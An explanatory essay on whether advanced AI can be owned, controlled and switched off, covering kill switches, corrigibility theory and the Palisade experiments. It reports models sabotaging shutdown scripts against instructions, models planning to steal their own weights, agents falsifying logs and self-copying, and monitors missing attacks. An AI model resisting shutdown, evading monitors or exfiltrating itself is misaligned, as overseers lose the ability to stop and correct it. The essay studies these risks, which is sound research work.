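# Whether advanced AI can be owned, controlled and switched off

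## What owning, controlling and switching off an AI system mean

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI systems that answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. People usually think of such a system as they would any other machine, with an owner who decides what it does and someone who can switch it off if it goes wrong. Switching AI off became a subject of public dispute in September 2026. Researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI might destroy humanity, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches, which are prepared ways to stop an AI system quickly. According to Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a bill to require something similar was already before the US Congress. Whether an AI system can be owned, controlled and switched off like other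 machines depends first on what it physically is.

### Weights, instances and copies

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a long calculation whose results depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the developer's computers feed the network a stretch of text, the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights again, rewarding useful answers and finished tasks. The developer ends up with a file containing the weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model.

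To run an AI model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of one or more chips, which then turn a user's text into a reply piece by piece. Each running copy is called an instance. A single instance can serve many users at once, and a popular model runs as many instances in several data centres, all loaded from identical files. Running a model does not usually change its weights, so an operator who ends an instance can start another from the same file.

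A hosted model runs only on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file for anyone to download. Either kind becomes an agent when somebody connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, and lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. Software called a harness passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model. The harness may run on a different company's machines from the model.

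"The AI" can therefore mean a file, one instance or all of them, an agent together with its harness and passwords, or the service that a company sells. Any of these can be spread across several places. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, that serving a model to users takes far less computing power than training it. As a result, the sites that could run a given system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it.

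### Ownership and effective control

Legal ownership is the set of rights the law gives over a thing, such as the rights to use it, keep others from using it and sell it. Effective control is the ability to decide what a system does and have that decision carried out. A car's owner usually also controls it, but the weights, chips, building, network connection and agent's accounts that make up an AI system may each have a different owner.

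Colgan and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased machines in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while the firm's own monitoring shows only falsified logs. The developer cannot stop the agent, despite having rights in the model. The firm could stop it but does not know that it should. The data centre's operator could disconnect the machines, but would need to be told which ones the agent is running on.

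Ownership and control are also separate for states. European policymakers worry that American cloud providers must obey American orders, and have proposed changing who owns the providers. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software, models and updates, and whoever controls those inputs would be able to switch it off. Control can also exist without ownership. When two think tanks proposed building shut-off mechanisms into AI chips, Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objected to the cost for chipmakers and added that users at home and abroad would worry about the US government unilaterally shutting down their computing.

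### Stopping, withdrawal and deletion

"Switching off" is as ambiguous as "the AI". Stopping a system means ending its running instances. The weights survive, so an operator who acted on a false alarm can restart the system. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for stopping low.

Withdrawing a model ends customers' access to it, but the developer keeps the weights and may go on running the model internally. Two Anthropic models were withdrawn worldwide in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

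Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights. For a hosted model, the developer would have to erase its own backups, get its cloud partners to erase theirs, and prove that no thief or employee had taken a copy, which is very hard. For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, deletion is not realistic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" once the weights are released.

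### Where the plug works

Still, the common view has a sound basis. Every instance needs chips, electricity and usually a network connection, and somebody controls the supply of each. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff switch is probably trivial to make: "You literally unplug a cable." He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but called doing the same globally almost impossible. Even in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that switching off is a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure.

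The computer scientist Hussein Abbass draws a similar boundary in RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. He separates centralised systems, which one operator fully controls, from decentralised ones with permission to act on other software, files and machines. Emergency shutdown is possible in theory and practice for centralised systems and much harder for decentralised ones. So an AI system can be switched off when its hardware is known, its operator is known and willing, and people can tolerate losing it. A chatbot in its developer's own data centre normally meets the first two conditions, but whether it meets the third depends on who relies on it.

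Companies' willingness to switch off their models deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, which argues that superhuman AI would be fatal, points out that models earn money running in corporate data centres. It says that when models planned in tests to steal their own weights, the companies explained each case away and kept the models online. Some of those explanations may have been correct, since a plan in an artificial test is weak evidence of what a model would do elsewhere. But Vermeer, who is much less alarmed, also doubts that companies would use an off switch if they had one, because shutting down would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage.

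Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

British officials once asked an AI researcher whether we could just unplug an AI system if it got too dangerous. The researcher's answer became a forum essay on "un-unpluggability", *Can't we just unplug it?*, which describes six properties that make all sorts of things hard to stop. The essay concentrates on these mechanics and sets aside the argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

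A system that gains power rapidly or imperceptibly can leave people too little time to switch it off, even if they have full access to the switch. The danger arises when people have neither early warning nor quick reactions, because either can make up for lacking the other. People may also know how influential a system is without perceiving that it is heading towards harm, much as a government may know its generals are powerful and not expect a coup. Such a direction is hard to detect in neural networks because researchers cannot reliably read a network's aims from its weights, and watching its behaviour gives no general guarantee about what it will do in new circumstances.

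Robustness means that no single failure brings the system down. Software engineers work hard to achieve this, and they plan explicitly for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. Anyone who wants to stop the service then has to find and disable every redundant part. Expansionism, the sixth property on the essay's list, makes stopping it harder, because something that copies itself keeps adding parts and replacing lost ones. Computer viruses and invasive species are the standard examples. The computer-security researcher Nicolas Papernot told Agence France-Presse that if an AI system spread a self-copying worm, defenders would have to interrupt all the copies at the same time, "device by device by device".

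According to the essay, the AI systems of its day lacked the skill to build such redundancy for themselves. That judgement now looks dated, as Colgan and colleagues write in October 2026 that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. They restrict their analysis to agents that cannot. They think pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

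Dependence means that removing a system would damage other things people value, as with a bank that is too big to fail, so those people have a reason to resist. The essay predicted that this would be the first obstacle to appear in practice, and that emotional attachment to AI companions would matter perhaps as much as economic need. Dependence also raises the awkward question of who "we" are when we talk about unplugging a system. Finally, defence covers anything a system could use against those trying to stop it, from hacking and propaganda to legal protection. Large companies and governments already have such defences.

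The essay argues mostly by analogy and doesn't estimate how likely an AI system is to acquire any of these properties, though it holds that any one of them would suffice if strong enough. Its most useful observation is that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to make their products reliable, fast-improving and indispensable. Robustness, rapidity and dependence can therefore develop without any misbehaviour by the AI.

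### Kill switches, level by level

*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out what a switch could consist of. It borrows the idea from refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. For AI, the paper distinguishes intervention levels, from hardware up to software. Each level has one or more intervention owners, the people or bodies with technical control over that means of shutdown. They need not own the AI or have developed it. The actions available at each level range from narrowly targeted to blunt.

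At the chip level, the narrow action is to disconnect a single chip, which the data centre's operator can do. A broad action would reach all chips of a given type. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that stops working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a related "operating license" for chips in 2024. The intervention owner would be whoever issues the signal or the licence. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that versions of the technology exist but that, according to the think tank, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

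A data centre's operator can shut down one customer's machines or disconnect the whole site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes an intermediate measure, limiting the connections among chips. The operator is the main party able to take these steps. The electricity utility can also cut the power, but this is less effective than it appears. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

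Network operators can block one internet address for a time or, more broadly, sever the connections between many addresses. The companies that carry traffic and the exchanges where their networks meet own this infrastructure. Isolating a facility completely means getting all of them to act, because one missed path leaves the agent connected.

The developer, or the cloud provider that hosts the model, controls access to it. Either can stop one customer's programs, or all outside programs, from sending the model requests. Neither action affects a copy running on somebody else's machines.

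Agent software allows the most precise control. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The business that deployed the agent is normally responsible for intervening. MuleSoft says a stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Colgan and colleagues point out that any such method can fail if an agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about.

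Feldgoise and colleagues stress that different incidents require different switches. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an address, an account or a harness may be enough. An agent that has left its test environment without the deployer's knowledge may require several broad actions at once, taken by switch owners who have never dealt with one another. Somebody has to trace the source of the activity, identify the least disruptive measure that would end it, find out who owns that measure and how to contact them, and check afterwards whether it worked.

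### Five conditions for a shutdown

Sienicki and Sienicki express the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

*C* = *f*(*L*, *O*, *A*, *I*, *D*, *B*)

Here *L* is the ability to locate the process, *O* how observable its behaviour is, *A* the availability of effective authority, *I* the ability to isolate or interrupt the components, *D* the dependence of important functions on the system, and *B* the availability of independent backup. They do not specify *f* and offer the formula only as a way of organising the factors. Combined with the mechanics of un-unpluggability, the factors reduce to five conditions:

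1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. Someone can locate the system, including every instance that matters.
3. Someone has the authority to stop it and can reach the intervention owner.
4. The system does not prevent the shutdown.
5. The cost of the shutdown is bearable.

Problems with an AI system can be hard to notice. Axios reports a test of the automated monitoring that Anthropic described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares who may order a halt under different legal and voluntary rules. Some give the power to a state authority, while others leave the decision to the organisation running the system and name no outside body.

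The conditions can also fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could deceive or persuade the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, feed them false monitoring data, or compromise the computers that would carry out the order. In that case, an analyst who treats the failures as independent and multiplies their small probabilities will underestimate the risk. This matters only for systems that are able to act this way and tend to do so, and how common that tendency is remains an empirical question.

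The consequences of losing a system can prevent its shutdown even when the other four conditions hold. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but be unable to use them because it has no workable alternative. They recommend keeping fallback systems and human expertise, and rehearsing the transition. The fallback must not be vulnerable to the same failure. A hospital whose backup runs on the same model as its main system would lose both if the developer withdrew that model.

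## The off-switch game: when a rational machine lets itself be stopped

A system can prevent its own shutdown, and theorists have asked whether a machine that reasons well about its goals would have a motive to do so. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that it nearly always would. A robot whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent robot has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct or fear of death. Russell's book *Human Compatible* extends the point to curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi and "more or less *any* definite objective", in a passage quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026).

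*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) puts the argument in mathematical form using a small model that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. An agent's first move takes it to a room on the left, a room on the right, or a state in which it stays off for good. It can make further moves from either room, but not from the off state. Most of the goals an agent might have are easier to reach with options left open, so optimal agents tend to avoid the off state. Concluding that this would lead to catastrophe requires the further premise that the agent would see disempowering humanity as necessary to stay on.

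In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts an earlier step in the argument. Staying on may help a machine fetch coffee, but the machine may also give weight to what people want, and resisting them would then serve one goal at the expense of another. He points out that an existential catastrophe would defeat many goals too. The coffee argument therefore shows that the machine has a reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it. Their strength depends partly on what the machine believes about the person at the switch, and a simple game makes that dependence precise.

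### Three moves and an error rate

In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, devised with Russell, a robot is considering some action. It has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is. It is uncertain about *U*, the value of the action to the human. Switching off has a value of 0.

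Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

Real people make mistakes. If the human errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring becomes

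0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This exceeds 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4, so the robot will defer to someone who is wrong a third of the time but bypass someone who is wrong half the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who always chooses correctly. They write the incentive to defer as

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better of the two remaining moves. With a perfectly rational human, Δ is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. Economists know the same reasoning as the value of information, since a rational person's veto tells the robot something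 about *U* that it did not know.

The result depends on the human having reasons for switching the robot off. If lightning switched it off half the time instead, waiting would cut the expected value from 2 to 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

### Why confidence erodes deference

The robot becomes less willing to defer as it becomes more confident in its judgment. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of confidence, with the same gain and loss of 10.

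| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Robot defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | 0.01 |

If a bad action would do as much harm as a good one would do good, a robot that leans towards acting defers only when the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own estimated chance of being wrong. A veto helps only when the robot has misjudged the action, and does harm when it blocks something worthwhile. A robot that is 99% sure expects to need correction once in a hundred cases, so it will not defer to a human who errs in two cases out of a hundred. The calculation uses the robot's confidence whether or not that confidence is justified, so a robot that is 99% sure but badly mistaken will also bypass that human.

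A robot that is certain about *U* defers only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard every refusal to defer as a defect. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Even a confident robot can have good reason to accept a veto if it recognises how much harm it might do. If it is still 99% sure of gaining 10 but has a 1% chance of losing 500, acting at once is worth 4.9. Deferring is worth 9.9 − 14.9*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less than about a third of the time.

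People also tend to err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human whose mistakes become rarer as the loss from a mistake grows. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the action's real value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value the human's judgement adds, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost if overruling happened at random.

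In the simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but also made it less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A developer under commercial pressure would therefore have a reason to reduce that uncertainty.

The game also has an acknowledged limitation, which is that the robot can learn about *U* only from the human at the switch. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. Later work relaxed other simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot see different things, and giving either of them more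 information can increase or decrease how much the robot defers.

### Misleading answers and unwanted information

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth shows that a small rate of error can break the result. He imagines an assistant called Rob deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. That advantage disappears if her answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2% of the time, which could happen because Rob mishears, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself.

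At an error rate of 2%, Rob might still listen to her answer, since it would lose nothing by doing so, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. A machine can therefore be willing to learn what people want without being willing to obey them, although the original game treated the two as nearly the same.

Rob's refusal is sensible if its confidence is well founded. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values correctly, since the machine would always check with a human. Neth's example shows that they would have to get the machine's starting beliefs right, and there is little reason to think this is easier.

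A second objection is that some agents may refuse free information. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule of probability. An agent may turn down evidence if it gives extra weight to worst cases, because the evidence might be misleading, or if it suspects that it could update wrongly. A realistic machine should suspect this, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general. I find the first objection stronger, since misleading answers are common and the second depends on how designers build the agent.

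Neth concedes that such an agent might defer most of the time, and that nothing in the design of current AI models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The objection therefore shows that deference is not guaranteed, but it cannot be used to predict how any particular system will behave.

### What a correctable machine would have to do

Allowing a shutdown is only one part of what safety researchers want. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set four conditions:

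1. It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes and creates new systems.

One approach they examined makes the agent indifferent to being shut down. If carrying on is worth 2 to the agent, its designers make shutting down worth 2 as well. The agent then gains nothing by stopping people from pressing the button, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken one, so the approach fails the third condition. None of the proposals met every condition. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where three of the four researchers worked, called the problem "wide-open".

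An agent that obeys every instruction it receives could also avoid shutdown by making sure the human never tells it to stop. *Human Control* (2023) therefore separates an early decision that can influence the human, a later decision to obey or disobey, and the shutdown itself, which counts as complete only when any subagents have stopped too.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for less than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when someone presses its button, should not try to cause or prevent the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest even this is hard to achieve.

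The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These moves change the probability of a press and nothing else. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
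- Moving probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent makes no difference to it.
- It plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

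An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be in that position. If an agent is indifferent between a short run and a longer one, then under the theorem's conditions a slight improvement to the longer run makes the agent prefer it and may lead it to resist shutdown. If the longer run becomes slightly worse instead, the agent may seek shutdown. Under the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, meaning the more it values later results, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

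The theorems show that a machine that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, not that every capable machine will resist shutdown. Thornley uses the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley proposes to drop the completeness condition, under which an agent with no preference between two options will come to prefer either one if it is improved even slightly. People violate this condition all the time. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while always preferring mint with chocolate chips to plain mint.

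*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is roughly the agent's life from start to shutdown. The agent may prefer one life to another of equal length because it has more money in its user's account, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad either is. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers what it reliably chooses and lacks a preference where it chooses at random.

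Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between definite lengths. Every action leaves some chance of an early or a late shutdown. With further assumptions about competent agents, he proves that the agent will never give anything up merely to shift probability from one length to another, a property he calls neutrality.

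His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip, then has a 90% chance of being stopped and a 10% chance of making two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but cuts the chance of being stopped to 10%. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximiser resists. The neutral agent instead compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none in a short life, and three rather than two in a long one, so it allows shutdown even though its designers have given it a terrible goal.

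The proof applies when resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal, and Thornley acknowledges that this condition can fail. The agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. It might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If surviving after resistance leads it to expect ten paperclips in a long life, allowing shutdown is no longer better for both a short and a long life, and neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only openly and with little effort, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. This is a prediction about what agents will believe, and it does not follow from the theorem.

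*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) takes a related approach. It models shutdown as part of a wider game in which a machine assists a human, and requires that blocking an instruction to stop always be worse for the machine than some other move.

### Tests on small models

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, tried to train this lack of preference. Their first agents collected coins on small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The agents played each grid 32 times and received less reward if they repeatedly chose the same length of time before shutdown. They learned to vary the length while still collecting coins efficiently. On new grids they collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents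 did, depending on the training algorithm.

The team then trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long tasks. The harder test used 500 prompts of a kind not used in training, in which a model could give up some of its score at every length to make a later shutdown more likely. Training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, but on only about 1% for Qwen and none for Llama afterwards.

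These results show that the training carries over to a somewhat different task, but a probability of 0.23 is still far from zero. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents and settings are simple, and that making the property robust may be as hard as giving a machine good goals. In a discussion of the work, one respondent concedes that the property alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown.

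Thorstad objects that neutrality about how long it runs can make an agent forgo rewards. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would still do so if the long run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that she is better off keeping the money whether or not she is jailed, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to cases like this that such reasoning is a mistake only if the agent prefers the outcome that the other choice makes more likely, and his agent has no such preference. That answers the charge of irrationality, but the agent still misses out on coins. This loss matters most where a machine should protect its own operation, and less where people decide how long it runs.

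### Which shutdowns matter

Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely dangerous resistance is. Thorstad argues that the usual formulation of the shutdown problem is too demanding because it covers every shutdown in every situation. He limits the problem to specified circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, the machine must shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, must not try to prevent such requests, and must otherwise be competent. In experiments, some models have finished a set of maths problems after a notice to stop. They fail the general test, but this is little evidence about whether they would fail the narrower one.

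Thorstad then adds a step to Thornley's setting, in which a human asks the agent to stop before it decides what to do about the button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change a machine's choice in a similar way, because it is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, and because a machine that cares about human preferences will also mind disobeying. The calculation with a loss of 500 supports the first reason, since a credible warning of disaster makes even a confident machine more willing to defer.

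It supports him only if the machine counts the disaster as a loss. An agent that values only paperclips would take an urgent request to stop mainly as a sign that someone is about to interfere. Thorstad accepts that defenders of the shutdown problem could argue that future machines will be badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but he objects that they have not yet done so.

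Thorstad makes a similar complaint about a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that training is equally likely to produce any set of rewards that fits the training data. On that assumption, many more sets favour some way of staying on than favour shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. Thorstad replies that training does constrain behaviour in new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He grants that this generalisation is imperfect, and that current training may include too few shutdown requests. His argument exposes gaps in the case for expecting catastrophic resistance, but does not show that machines will comply.

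### Making shutdown the goal

Russell argues that a machine can resist shutdown because shutdown frustrates its goal. A more unusual proposal is that designers could make shutdown the goal. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops a version with a secondary goal of being helpful, which the machine pursues while it cannot get itself switched off.

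The design puts the machine inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with an off button in the space between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability should give the machine a quick way out of it. For example, if designers worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that shuts the machine down when it first visits. A machine that gains such access can then immediately reach its goal of being shut down, and has no reason to use its new ability for anything else. No human has to notice the danger or resist the temptation to keep a profitable system running.

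Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system under four assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system at that weaker level before building a dangerous one.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions rather strong and describes how each could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or capabilities may jump past the level that should trigger the alarm. A machine might delay its shutdown to finish other work, build helpers to keep it off, or shut itself down destructively. People may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner wall and trying again. A society could also come to depend on a machine that works well for years and then finds the way out.

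An older objection is that a machine that wants to be switched off may manipulate people into doing it, for instance by threatening harm. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Conitzer suggests making the button easier for the machine to reach than the people are, which again depends on judging the machine's abilities correctly.

### Has anyone proved that control is impossible?

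Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control an AI system more capable than they are. One of his arguments is that a perfectly obedient machine ordered to disobey would disobey whether it followed the order or refused it. This paradox shows that no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words. It does not rule out a machine that stops whenever a person tells it to, because "stop" is not a contradictory order.

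He also appeals to the fact that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in a given way. But engineers don't need such a method. They can restrict themselves to designs they are able to check, or put the off switch in separate hardware. The limit is more troubling in practice for large neural networks, which nobody designed to be easy to check, although this difficulty comes from current engineering and has not been proven for all advanced AI.

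A self-driving car told to stop might halt in the middle of a motorway, or it might use its own judgement and pull over somewhere safe. Halting follows the order more exactly, but pulling over is safer, so perfect obedience can conflict with good results. The same conflict arises in the off-switch game, because a robot that always defers will sometimes give up a good action when a person makes a mistake. Designers can accept that loss in exchange for control, so the conflict does not prove that control is impossible.

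The remaining case rests on experience. Nobody has demonstrated a method that would keep a far more capable system under control, and more than a decade of incomplete solutions to the shutdown problem is evidence that it is hard. Neth suggests it is hard because strong assumptions about how machines reason allow interesting proofs that may not apply to real systems, while weaker assumptions apply widely but prove little. A proof of impossibility has the same problem, because it too must assume something about every advanced AI.

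It would also have to cover a machine's abilities, not just its motives. Conitzer cites Yampolskiy's own distinction between controlling what a system is motivated to do and controlling what it is able to do. Deference, corrigibility and neutrality concern motivation, while sandboxes and power switches limit ability. A machine motivated to resist shutdown may still be unable to, and none of these arguments rules that out for every advanced system.

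## The Palisade experiments: models that interfere with their own shutdown

The off-switch game and Thornley's theorems describe ideal reasoners. Palisade Research, a US non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied what real language models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. It announced its first results in 2025. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports a much larger series of more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several leading models sometimes disabled the mechanism meant to shut them down, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

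### The set-up

A trial has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model control of a computer and ask it to solve a short list of simple maths problems. The model fetches each problem by running a command.
2. In many versions, the instructions add that a message may announce a shutdown and that the model should allow it.
3. Partway through the list, a message warns the model that its next request for a problem will start a program that shuts the machine down.
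4. The model can make the request, which ends the session with the list unfinished, or it can do something else.

Interference meant altering or disabling the shutdown program so that the machine stayed on. Palisade counted a trial as resistance only if this worked and the model went on to answer later problems. Nothing in the instructions suggested interfering.

In the first hundred trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the program 79 times. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 never resisted in those early experiments, whether or not the instructions mentioned shutdown. But Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, was the most resistant model in the later series.

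### How much the instructions matter

Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were given no instruction about it. He does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Some trials told the models to allow the shutdown. When this instruction was in the user's message, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of trials. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the message added that it should accept shutdown even with the task unfinished. It fell to 2% when the message said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". In the 2025 experiments, codex-mini, a small OpenAI model for programming, also prevented shutdown in 47% of trials when told to allow it even if it had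 not finished.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes this prompt, a standing set of directions that the model receives before anything a user types. OpenAI trains its models to put these directions ahead of the user's, so the instruction should carry more weight there, and Palisade could not explain the result. AI Democratic Governance's *Shutdown resistance* attributes the highest rate, 97%, to Grok 4. That model resisted 72% of the time with the plain instruction in the user's message, so the higher figure probably comes from trials that used the system prompt.

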